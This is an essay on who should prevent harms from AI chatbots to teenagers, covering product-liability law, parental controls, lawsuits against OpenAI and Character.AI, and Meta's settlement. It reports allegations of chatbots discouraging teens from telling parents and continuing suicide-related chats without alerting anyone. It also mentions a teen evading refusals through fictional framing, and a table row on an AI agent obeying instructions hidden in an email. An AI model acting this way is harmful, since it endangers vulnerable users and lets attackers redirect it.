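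The order follows from how much each measure depends on what people do. Once a hazard is removed, nobody has to remember to avoid it. A guard works until somebody removes it, but a warning works only if the user sees it, understands it and acts on it every time.

For a chatbot, training the model not to encourage self-harm is a design measure. A separate filter that checks its replies is a guard, and a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes is a warning. A parental control is a guard that the company supplies but the parent has to set up.

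American product liability law has a similar rule. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary by the American Law Institute, treats a product's design as defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Comment l to section 2 adds that a warning is no "substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". Among its reasons are that a warning may not reach users, and that they may be inattentive or lack the motivation to follow it. The previous *Restatement*, from 1965, let sellers assume that people would read and heed their warnings.

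Under this rule, an adequate warning is normally enough when no safer design is reasonable. A kitchen knife has to be sharp, and a chatbot that helps adults write crime novels has to be able to describe a murder. Deciding whether a safer design is reasonable still means comparing its cost with the harm it would prevent. Comment l is about warnings, so it applies to parental controls only by analogy. The analogy is good for a control that hardly anybody finds, but poor for a curfew that the phone enforces every night. How judges apply such rules to chatbots is a separate matter.

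### What happened with child-resistant caps

Medicine bottles are a useful historical test case because parents could already prevent poisonings by locking the cupboard. Under a 1970 law, the United States began requiring child-resistant packaging for aspirin in 1972 and for most oral prescription drugs in 1974. The caps are not fully childproof, since a package can pass the official test even if a fifth of the young children who try it open it within ten minutes.

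In *The Safety Effects of Child-Resistant Packaging for Oral Prescription Drugs* (1996), Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, estimated how the packaging affected deaths among children under five. After allowing for changes in the use of the drugs and for the general decline in accidental deaths, he found that the death rate was up to 45% lower than it would have been without the packaging, or about 460 fewer deaths from 1974 to 1992. His later study of aspirin found that the packaging reduced the death rate by about a third.

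W. Kip Viscusi's *The Lulling Effect* (1984) found that aspirin poisonings had been falling anyway, and detected no clear extra benefit from safety caps. Poisonings from other painkillers, which did not yet need such caps, had risen. Viscusi argued that the caps had lulled parents into leaving medicines within reach, and that some parents left bottles open because the caps were so awkward. He estimated that this caused about 3,500 additional poisonings a year. He also noted that bottles with safety caps accounted for 40% of aspirin poisonings in 1972 and 73% in 1978.

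That last figure is weak evidence, since the share would rise as capped bottles replaced the old ones even if parents were exactly as careful as before. The rise in other poisonings is harder to explain away, but families were also switching from aspirin to paracetamol in those years, and more bottles in more homes would mean more accidents. Viscusi and Rodgers also measured different things. A cap that slows a child down may turn a fatal dose into two tablets and a frightened phone call, which would reduce deaths more than poisonings. (Rodgers worked for the agency that enforced the rule, which is a reason to want his results checked, though not to dismiss them.)

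The lulling effect can be real and still be smaller than the caps' benefit. Suppose that 10% of parents leave the bottle within reach, and that the caps raise this to 15%. If a cap stops four children in five, the share of homes where a child gets the tablets falls from 10% to 3%. The share of parents leaving the bottle within reach would have to rise fivefold, to 50%, to cancel the benefit. If the cap stopped only one child in five, the share of homes where a child gets the tablets would rise to 12%, and the caps would do more harm than good.

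Lulling is therefore most dangerous when a weak safeguard looks strong. Parent alerts that often fail to arrive are a better example of this than reliable refusals. Viscusi's point about other painkillers may also apply here, since parents who hear that ChatGPT has a teen version might relax about companion apps that have nothing similar.

In the mid-1990s, regulators changed the design again by requiring tests to show that adults aged 50 to 70 could open the packages. They did this partly because people who struggle with a cap tend to leave it off. Telling people to try harder would have cost manufacturers less, but it would probably have been much less effective.

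### Whom experts and the public hold responsible

Experts on AI risk mostly say that preventing harm is the job of developers and governments. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks. One of these risks was overreliance and unsafe use, which includes emotional dependence on AI.

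The experts rated seven kinds of actor on how responsible each was for addressing a risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily), and on how vulnerable each was to it.

| Actor | Median responsibility | Median vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 4–5 for nearly all risks | Typically 3–4 |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | 4–5 for most risks | Not summarised |
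| Users | At most "moderate" | 4–5 for nearly all risks |
| Other people affected by AI | 2–3 for most risks | 4–5 for nearly all risks |

Saeri and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about how responsible users are. In their results, users have moderate responsibility at most, but in their discussion, users are among the actors with "moderate to high" responsibility for many risks. Either way, developers have much more responsibility than users. One expert compared AI to social media, where individuals are responsible for sharing false stories but the platforms are the best place to intervene.

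The study is good evidence of what these experts think but much weaker evidence of who can prevent harm at the lowest cost. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask what any precaution would cost or whether it would work. "Responsible" combined who should act, who has the skills to act, and who contributes to the harm, so the answers don't show which of these an expert had in mind. Parents were not a category. People worried about AI may also be more likely to join such a panel, and 79% of the members whose region is known came from Europe or North America. Seeing one another's answers can correct experts' misunderstandings, but it can't settle a moral disagreement, and Saeri and colleagues say much of the disagreement about responsibility is moral.

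*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies, with 1,153 participants in total, in which people strongly blamed both the developers and the users of a harmful AI system. Giving a simple explanation for the system's decision did not affect blame unless the explanation was openly discriminatory, which increased blame for both groups. The decision's unfairness mattered most to how much people blamed developers, while its harmfulness mattered most to how much they blamed users.

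These studies covered systems that make consequential decisions about people, so a "user" was more like an employer with a screening tool than a mother who hadn't linked an account. Still, they suggest that blaming a user doesn't necessarily absolve the developer.

In practice, the person operating an AI system may get more than their share of the blame when it causes harm. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, use the term "liability sink" for a human operator who absorbs the blame for an AI system's output without having created or fully understood it. One example they give is the self-driving car crash that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. They propose writing down in advance who has which task, in the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O", and then looking for tasks that nobody has, that two parties have, or that nobody has communicated.

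Applying this method to parent alerts shows that nobody is assigned to alert the parent during the delay after accounts are linked, or to respond when the linked parent is the danger.

### Models that anyone can download

All of this assumes that the developer still controls its model. A developer loses that control when it releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It can't correct bad answers in copies people have already downloaded, or withdraw those copies. Someone who builds a companion app on the model can remove its safeguards.

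A developer can take precautions most easily before it releases a model. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, test how hard the safeguards are to remove, and withhold a model that fails badly. After release, the company that offers the model to the public is usually best placed to prevent harm, because it sets the app's instructions and can filter replies and check users' ages. When a teenager runs the model on a home computer, there is no such company, and a parent may be the only person who can intervene.

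It seems better to divide the duty to prevent harm by time than to place it all on one party. The developer would answer for what it could have foreseen and fixed before release, and the app maker for what it changed or failed to check. A "last clear chance" rule instead holds the last party in the chain responsible, because it had the final opportunity to prevent the harm. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa find that this kind of rule generally fails to give both parties the right reasons to take care. For open-weight models, it would never hold the developer responsible, even when a day's work before release would have saved thousands of app makers from solving the same problem. Making the developer pay for everything that anyone later does with its model would probably end most open releases, along with their benefits for researchers and small companies.

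### Matching harms to parties

The table applies the same questions to some common harms. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence so far, and better cost figures could change it. For deliberate misuse, the useful comparison is between the parties willing to prevent the harm, because a scammer could always prevent a scam at no cost by not attempting it.

| Harm | Who has the knowledge | Who has the power | Who can prevent it at the lowest cost |
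|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot describes suicide methods or flirts with a child | Developer | Developer | Developer, by design |
| A teenager loses sleep to late-night chats | Family | Family, with a tool from the company or phone maker | Family |
| An ordinary answer is dangerous for one particular child | Family | Developer | Both: the family supplies the fact and the developer builds the response |
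| Nobody responds to a teenager in crisis | Developer sees the signs; family knows the child | Parent, or a crisis service if home is unsafe | Both |
| A child passes as an adult in many apps | Family; phone maker or app store, if it has checked | Phone maker, app store and developers | Probably the phone maker or app store, with one check for all apps |
| A company trains on chats that users wanted to keep private | User knows the preference | Developer | Developer, by asking or by leaving training off |
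| An AI agent obeys instructions hidden in an email | Developer | Developer, and any business that deploys the agent | Developer, by limiting what the agent can reach |
| Someone uses a chatbot to scam or harass others | The wrongdoer; developer sees patterns | Developer and police | Developer for what it can detect, police for the rest |
| A companion app runs an open-weight model without safeguards | Developer before release, app maker afterwards | The same | Developer for flaws it could foresee, app maker for what it changes or fails to check |

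## How do courts treat settings, terms and parental supervision after someone is harmed?

A court decides whether a particular company broke a legal duty and whether that caused a particular harm. This is a narrower job than writing rules, where it helps to know who could have prevented a harm most easily. Parental controls can help the company's case if the family never used an available setting, or the family's case if a setting was missing, hidden or broken.

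The chatbot cases are at an early stage, so most of what families and states say about ChatGPT is still allegation. A few judges have ruled on whether claims against chatbot companies can go ahead. Cases against social media companies have reached juries, and Meta lost twice in March 2026.

### What each side has to prove

American plaintiffs usually bring several claims at once, and a parental control matters differently to each.

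| Claim | What the plaintiff has to show | How a parental control can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The product's design was unsafe and caused the harm | A better control, or one that starts on, may count as the safer design |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a risk and didn't warn people adequately | A setting that parents never hear about warns nobody |
| Negligence | The company took less care than was reasonable | Offering a control is some evidence of care |
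| Deceptive practices | The company misled consumers about something important | The company's description of the control may be the misleading part |

A design defect is a flaw in a product's design, so every copy has it. Plaintiffs can often sue over a design defect under strict liability, which means they don't have to prove that the company was careless. In their *Complaint* (2025) against OpenAI, Matthew and Maria Raine allege a design defect and a failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence.

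California gives plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or that its design caused the harm. In the second case, the company then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, so it has to explain how users benefited from its default settings.

Companies often defend themselves by blaming the user or the family. One such defence is misuse, meaning that the user did something with the product that its maker didn't intend. In California, misuse defeats a design claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. Standing on an office chair to change a light bulb, for example, is misuse that a chair maker could reasonably foresee.

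A company can also argue that the user broke its terms. Contract terms carry less weight in injury cases than one might expect. Under the 1998 *Restatement*, whose rule on warnings and safer designs came up earlier, a seller's disclaimer doesn't bar a valid claim that a new product injured someone. (That rule is about products, which is one reason companies would like a court to call a chatbot a service.)

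Comparative fault usually reduces an award instead of ending the case. If a jury valued a father's loss at $1 million and put 20% of the fault on him for ignoring an alert, he would get $800,000. If it put 90% of the fault on him, he would still get $100,000 in California but nothing in a Florida negligence case, because Florida bars plaintiffs who are more than half to blame for their own harm from recovering damages.

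A parent's failure to supervise can likewise normally reduce what the parent recovers for their own loss, though courts generally don't hold it against an injured child's own claim. The company has to show that the parent was careless and that more care would have made a difference. With adoption rates below 1%, it is hard to argue that a parent who didn't use a setting was less careful than an ordinary parent.

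### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. She sued the company, its founders and Google that October. Her lawyers call it the first wrongful-death suit against an AI company in the United States.

Character.AI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that its chatbot was a service, not a product, and that its users had a First Amendment right to receive what the chatbot wrote. In May 2025 the judge let much of the case go ahead. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), she treated the app as a product because Garcia's claims were about specific design features. She accepted that the company could raise its users' free-speech rights, but she wasn't prepared to hold that the chatbot's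 output was protected speech. In July the court refused to let the company appeal immediately.

At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling didn't establish that the app was defective or caused the boy's death. No jury decided those questions either, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

The ruling still matters for the argument about settings because it distinguishes what a chatbot says from how the company built it. If a mother sues over one cruel sentence, the company can argue that her claim is about speech. That defense is much weaker if her claim is that the app never checked her son's age.

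Other judges have drawn the line between products and services differently. In 2023 a California state court dismissed a negligent design claim against Meta because it thought Facebook was more like a service. That same year, a federal court in northern California handling a large group of social media cases assessed the platforms feature by feature instead of classifying each one as a product or a service. It let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the platforms lacked effective parental controls. A missing or weak control can therefore be part of the alleged defect, which is nearly the opposite of the defence that parents should have used the available controls.

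### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the company released an unsafe product without adequate warnings.

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT caused his death. Some parts of its defense are stronger than others.

OpenAI's first defense is misuse. Lawler reports in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* that the company attributed the harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". "Unforeseeable" matters most, given what California requires, and is also the hardest of these claims to defend. When other families asked a court to group their cases, their lawyers cited a Pew finding that twice as many teenagers used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024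 as in the year before. Teenagers in distress also confide in whatever will respond to them. OpenAI had trained its model to offer crisis resources, which it probably wouldn't have done if it couldn't foresee people needing them.

OpenAI also relied on its terms, which barred teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent. According to Lawler, the terms also prohibited bypassing its safeguards and using the product for suicide or self-harm. The self-harm rule is the kind that Klyman criticised, since a suicidal teenager breaks it by expressing suicidal thoughts to the chatbot. The consent rule is weak too, because a company that doesn't contact the parent doesn't find out whether they consented.

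OpenAI's argument that Adam got around its safeguards is stronger. The company says he sometimes pretended that his questions were about a fictional character, and a user who lies to get past a refusal does make the company's task harder. But teenagers often claim to be asking for someone else, so a jury could reasonably decide that OpenAI should have expected this too.

OpenAI's account of the conversations may be its strongest evidence. The company says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he told it he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). A long history of risk makes it harder to prove that the chatbot caused the death. The repeated referrals help OpenAI by showing that the model often recognised the danger, but they also help the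 plaintiffs because the conversations continued anyway.

OpenAI says Adam told ChatGPT that he had reached out to relatives and they had ignored him, according to Wikipedia's article *Raine v. OpenAI*. What a very unhappy boy typed may be a poor guide to what his parents saw or did. It could also count against the company if the chatbot went on talking with him alone, since his message was some reason to think nobody else knew about his distress.

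The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to work.

OpenAI can't say that the Raines left its parental controls off, because ChatGPT had none until 29 September 2025, five months after Adam died. The Raines might also be able to tell a jury that OpenAI built the controls within weeks of their lawsuit, and ask why it hadn't done so before. Courts usually don't let plaintiffs use a later improvement as proof of earlier carelessness, since that would punish companies for fixing things, but California's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that the state's version of this rule doesn't cover strict liability claims.

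### Do the terms bind a teenager?

A minor in the United States can usually cancel a contract, including one made by tapping "I agree". If Adam's agreement with OpenAI doesn't bind him, his breach of it should carry little weight. OpenAI could point out that some courts have refused to let minors reject a service's terms while still using it. It could also argue that even terms that don't bind a teenager may show what use the company intended, which is relevant to misuse.

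The same question could arise in *Doe v. OpenAI*, a proposed class action over how OpenAI acquired children's data. A mother and her two children filed it in a federal court in California on 13 October 2026. If OpenAI argues that users agreed to this in its terms, the children can respond that they were too young to agree. No court has ruled on that in the case.

If the argument succeeded, it would affect more than one lawsuit. A company could no longer treat a fourteen-year-old's tap on "Accept" as permission to train on her chats, and would need a parent's agreement or some other legal basis. But success wouldn't prove that a chatbot was unsafe, since a contract can be unenforceable even when the product works perfectly.

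### Thirty-three cases before one judge

The Raines' case is now part of a larger proceeding. Judge Stephen Murphy brought together 12 cases against OpenAI from four counties on 3 February, in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). OpenAI supported the move, but the Raines opposed it. They had a practical reason to, since the order paused every case until a trial judge took over. By 1 December there were 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

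In their request for coordination, the lawyers for seven of the other plaintiffs listed the features they consider defective, including a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, a tendency to agree with the user, and constant availability. These allegations suit a product claim because OpenAI decided on each feature. Two of the features, memory and constant availability, correspond to settings that parents can now change.

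The central legal question is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI describes it in court filings as a "software-based service". If the judge agrees, the families lose their strict liability claims but could still pursue their negligence claims, which require them to prove carelessness.

Even if ChatGPT is a product, the families have to explain what OpenAI should have designed differently. The National Law Review article quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers don't know precisely why a model chooses one word over another. Nobody at OpenAI programmed the sentences that Adam read, so a defendant could argue that there was no particular design decision to correct. That seems right about individual sentences, but the argument is much weaker for the rest of the product, because people at OpenAI decided whether memory was on by default and what happened after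 a user repeatedly mentioned suicide.

Two further defences could end the cases before a court considers parental supervision. OpenAI cites Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from many claims over what other people post. That defence fits a chatbot less well than a forum, because a chatbot writes its own replies. The First Amendment argument from the Garcia case is also still unresolved.

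A newer case in the group could test the parental-fault defence more directly. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, more than six months after ChatGPT introduced parental controls. His family alleges that ChatGPT drew him into bleak philosophical conversations and did not end them or alert anyone when he said he was thinking of suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says he had no history of mental health problems and that the police found no family or emotional cause.

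His father said the family had felt he was completely safe, and a parent who sees no danger has no reason to look for a setting. OpenAI could cite the father's statement as evidence that nobody was supervising him, but it would be odd for OpenAI to benefit from the family's sense of safety after telling parents that its product was safe for teenagers. Even a linked account would have helped only if OpenAI's system had detected the danger and someone had sent an alert in time.

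### What juries decided about social media

Kaley, the young woman whose Los Angeles trial made Project MYST public, won her case in March 2026. The jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent and failed to warn of the risks. It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube.

Meta argued to the jury that her difficulties came from a troubled home life. Her lawyer cited MYST against the company. Under California law, negligence only has to be a substantial factor in the harm, not the only cause, so jurors could believe that her home life was hard and still find against both companies.

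The 70–30 split leaves no share for Kaley or her mother. The verdict shows that blaming the family doesn't reliably work, even when there is real evidence of trouble at home. But this was one jury and one family, so it doesn't show that juries reject parental fault in general.

The Oakland trial over Meta's safety claims shows how a control can become evidence against the company that offers it. Meta had promoted its Take a Break control to parents and the public. The states used its 1.8% adoption rate, and testimony that managers had refused to turn it on by default, to argue that Meta knew the control did little. Meta settled in the second week, before a verdict, without admitting wrongdoing, as Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*.

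New Mexico's case was also about what Meta had told people. In March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. That is more than 60 times Kaley's award, largely because the law allows up to $5,000 for each violation. At that maximum, $375 million corresponds to 75,000 violations. In August a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harms to young people, Tech Policy Press reported.

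If Meta blamed parents, the state could point to testimony from its expert, Anna Lembke, linking heavy use with parents' attempts to limit it. The link matters more in court than as research, because it suggests that many parents did supervise their children and that supervision wasn't enough.

Meta said it would appeal the New Mexico verdict, and Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal the one in Los Angeles. Neither verdict binds judges in the chatbot cases, but both give OpenAI's lawyers reason to doubt that a jury will sympathise with a defence that relies on parents.

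### When the advertised safety feature becomes the complaint

States have begun to make a similar argument about chatbots. Kentucky was the first to sue a chatbot company when it sued Character.AI in early 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI.

Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state's lawsuit begins with a screenshot of ChatGPT's page about parental controls. The first numbered paragraph of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) reads "Not so." The state alleges that OpenAI aimed its safety messages at families, and cites a LinkedIn advertisement, quoted by the marketing news site PPC Land, which told parents that "always-on teen safety protections and additional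 parental controls are built into ChatGPT". Florida also alleges that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, know ChatGPT isn't safe, especially for minors, according to Gold's *Florida sues OpenAI, alleging it's unsafe for children*.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The states share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical. Their main charge is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). To varying degrees the suits stress what the company told parents. They also object to the "12+" and "13+" age ratings OpenAI chose for its app, and say that some of its safeguards are easy to get around. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered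 safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026).

This theory removes several of OpenAI's best defences. A state that sues over a misleading statement doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, so a teenager's earlier illness is mostly irrelevant. Whether a family linked its accounts doesn't matter either. If anything, a parent who became less watchful after seeing the advertisement is an example of the harm.

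The states still have to show that OpenAI said something misleading, which could be difficult. The sentence in the LinkedIn advertisement was literally true, since ChatGPT did have teen protections and parental controls. Florida has to argue that an ordinary parent would read more into it, for example that the protections work reliably. OpenAI can reply that it tells parents its alerts may miss some cases. A vague phrase such as "core to our mission" is even harder to prove false.

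Specific promises are riskier for a company. For about three weeks after OpenAI announced its alerts about eating disorders, parents who linked an account had less protection than the company had described. A court might excuse this as a short delay, but anyone can check the company's claim against the dates.

The states' evidence may also be out of date. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), all of it may concern events before August, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. The states answer that the new version isn't clearly safer. Common Sense Media published its critical test results only the week before the states sued. Those results could support claims about what OpenAI has advertised since August, but they do little to show whether an advertisement from the spring was misleading when it ran.

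When Florida sued OpenAI, the company publicly pointed to its stricter experience for minors, its age prediction, its use of the safer version when it is unsure of someone's age, and its tools for parents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. Listing these protections is a sensible answer to a charge of carelessness, but it is riskier against a charge of deception because it gives the states more claims to test.

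A fair objection to the theory is that it could discourage companies from telling parents about their controls. If advertising an imperfect control invites a lawsuit, companies might stop mentioning it, and fewer parents would find it when awareness is already poor. But a company that says nothing about a known danger can face a failure-to-warn claim. It would be better to describe the control accurately, including how often it fails, though no company has been keen to do that.

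Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents, friends or the authorities what they have told the chatbot. If Arizona proves this, OpenAI will find it very difficult to blame a parent for not knowing.

### When a control helps the company, and when it doesn't

No ruling or verdict so far has favoured a company because a family had left a control off, partly because the best cases for that defence haven't been decided. If a father linked his account, got an accurate alert within the hour and ignored it, a jury could well put some of the fault on him, and the company would have a strong argument that it had done what it promised. That argument would be weaker if he had never linked the account, weaker still if he had never heard of linking, and almost nonexistent if the control would have made no difference.

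A safety control can also help a company without shifting blame to the family. It is evidence of reasonable care in a negligence claim, and it may persuade a jury not to add punitive damages. A protection that works automatically should help most, since the company doesn't have to explain why so few people used it. OpenAI makes this kind of defence when it claims that ChatGPT urged Adam Raine to get help more than 100 times.

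Safety controls have counted against companies in court when company records showed that hardly anyone used the controls, as in Oakland. They could also count against OpenAI as evidence that a safer design was possible all along.

Nobody yet knows whether monitoring teenagers' chats gives a company new legal duties. In a federal lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company that scans conversations and has people review the worst ones will find it harder to argue that it couldn't have known. But if courts hold monitoring against companies too readily, they would reward companies that don't monitor chats.

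Under American law, however, someone who volunteers to protect another person can be liable for doing it carelessly, if that person relied on the help or the carelessness made things worse. If a lifeguard offers to watch a child and then wanders off, the child is in more danger than with no lifeguard, because the mother has stopped watching too. Parent alerts could have the same effect if a mother links her account, sees that alerts are on and stops asking her daughter how she is. If the alert never comes, OpenAI could argue that it warned her the system might miss some cases, but she could reply that she would have kept asking if the company had offered no alerts.

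## How do laws and settlements divide the work between parents and companies?

Courts usually get involved after someone has been harmed. Legislators, regulators and attorneys general can set rules in advance, and they disagree about how much of the work to leave to parents.

### Two models of regulation

The law professor Gaia Bernstein, in *Gatekeeping Screen Time*, sorts American laws on children's screen time into two models. Under her Parent Gatekeeper Model, parents decide what a child may do, and companies have to give them the means. A law might require a parent's consent before a minor can use social media, for example. Under her Tech Liability Model, companies have to protect children themselves, for instance by leaving out features known to keep users online for longer. ("Liability" is broader here than paying damages after a lawsuit.)

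Bernstein argues that laws must regulate companies directly to reduce screen time. Parents have tried to be gatekeepers for years, and screen time kept rising. A child hooked on a game keeps asking, and a parent who is tired of arguing and faces a complicated consent screen often gives in. Bernstein thinks companies know this. They would prefer no regulation, but if they must have some, they want it to rely on parents, because that shifts responsibility away from companies and children stay online.

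She also argues that a ban on addictive features for minors can work with much less personal information than a parental consent law, which has to connect an age to a particular child. Some parental laws also let parents see a teenager's communications, including one that Utah passed in 2023 and replaced in 2024. She sees no general conflict between protecting privacy and reducing screen time, since companies funded by advertising make money from both personal data and the time people spend online, and limits on either weaken the same business.

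The Parent Gatekeeper Model, though, covers both laws that require a parent's consent and laws that require companies to offer parental controls. A child whose parent ignores a consent request isn't supposed to get an account, while a child whose parent ignores an email about parental controls has the account without the controls. A consent law is therefore a kind of parent-locked default, and low adoption rates for optional tools are weak evidence of how well it works. Its weak points are children who lie about their age and parents who say yes to end an argument.

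Another objection is that a law has to survive in court. Bernstein thinks technology companies have used free speech claims to distract legislators from the question of which model works best. But a design rule that a judge blocks protects nobody, so legislators have to consider both. (This doesn't clearly favour the parental model, since judges have blocked laws of both kinds.)

Her argument is about screen time, but it is stronger for a chatbot's answers, because parents at least know when bedtime is, while they can't check the answers beforehand.

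She does accept laws that combine the models, as long as parents get their new powers no earlier than companies get their duties. She warns that broad parental laws, if they come first, could block the others. The carbon tax experiments give this crowding-out worry some indirect support. A legislator could fairly reply that the parental law may be the only one with enough votes this year.

### What Meta agreed to

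The settlement that ended the Oakland trial in August 2026 combines both models. Meta says 52 attorneys general have settled, including the one from Texas, which has its own agreement. The two deals could cost Meta about $18 billion, including $17.1 billion for the multistate deal, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the federal judge has approved the deal with 29 states. Florida and New Mexico did not join, and New Mexico's attorney general told Fortune (2026) that the deal was weaker than what his state had won at trial.

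The main terms for teenagers on Instagram and Facebook are:

| Feature | How a teenager's account starts | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time limit | Two hours across both apps | A supervising parent can loosen it |
| Night block | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. | A supervising parent can loosen it |
| Notifications | Muted from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and in school hours | A supervising parent can loosen it |
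| Personalised feed | On | The teenager, or a parent once supervision is on |
| Autoplay | On | The teenager, or a parent once supervision is on |

Meta must also interrupt teenagers with a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and again when they reach 60 and 90 minutes in a day. It must hide like counts and disable filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Most of these changes are due within six months of the settlement taking effect, according to Reuters' *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026), so it is too early to measure results.

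The limits are looser than they look. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the two hours, and messaging stays available all night. The California State Assembly paper puts American teenagers' average social media use at 4.8 hours a day in 2024. A teenager who spends two of those hours on Instagram and the rest on TikTok and YouTube won't notice the limit.

### Linking accounts to get out of a limit

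With most parental controls, a family links accounts to get a protection. Under the settlement, a family links accounts to loosen one.

Suppose a sixteen-year-old edits videos for a school club and needs a third hour on Instagram on Saturdays. Her mother is happy to allow it, but first the two of them have to join their accounts through Meta's supervision tool. After that, her mother can see:

- how long her daughter spends on the apps, including on messages and long videos;
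- the usernames of her daughter's connections, of everyone who messages her, and of anyone she reports;
- a daily notice of each adult her daughter has communicated with directly for the first time, with a link to that person's profile;
- notices of repeated searches about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders;
- any second account that her daughter links or that Meta thinks is hers.

The list doesn't include what the messages say. Even so, it is a lot to hand over for one more hour of editing.

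This arrangement is much safer for families who do nothing, because their teenagers keep the limits. It also makes adoption rates harder to interpret. Snapchat's rate of under 1% meant that parental supervision protected few teenagers. But if supervision on Instagram rises to 30%, parents may be watching more closely, or many teenagers may have persuaded their parents to lift the two-hour limit. Nobody could tell which unless Meta published how many supervised accounts have looser settings.

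The settlement bars Meta from recommending or preselecting weaker settings than the defaults for parents. But Meta has no reliable way to confirm that a supervising "parent" is one, as EFF (2026) points out, so some teenagers may link their accounts to someone else, such as an older cousin, who will agree to looser settings.

### Limits on age-check errors

All this depends on Meta knowing who is a teenager. Within a year, it has to apply some form of age assurance to every user in the participating states. If it hasn't assessed a new user's age after 14 days, that user gets a teen account, whatever age they gave.

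The settlement also caps how often a method may mistake a minor for an adult:

| Method | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology available from outside companies | 3% | 10% |
| Meta's own, after one year | 7% | 14% |
| Meta's own, after two years | 5% | 10% |

Meta's own method could treat up to 7% of users aged 13 to 15 as adults in the first year, and up to 5% in the second. For comparison, ChatGPT's system reportedly missed about 12% of minors of all ages.

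The caps exclude cases in which a user tricks the method. If a boy gets his brother to pose for a face scan, Meta doesn't have to count the error, though it must look for signs of this and check again. There is also no cap on how many adults Meta can mistake for teenagers. It could meet every target by misclassifying large numbers of adults, who would then have to appeal. Meta has a commercial reason not to do this, since adults who can't open Instagram after midnight see fewer adverts.

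### The auditor

An independent auditor will check whether Meta does what it promised. The auditor can see internal documents and raw data, talk to staff, and report concerns directly to a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations don't bind the company. Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential.

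Several critics object that the audit covers Meta's tools but not their effects on teenagers. In a discussion recorded in *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026), Matthew Lawrence noted that the auditor looks at whether Meta has set up the time limits and age checks, but nobody is responsible for monitoring compulsive use. Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, wants to know whether teenagers sleep and concentrate better, not only whether Meta showed the right notification to the right users.

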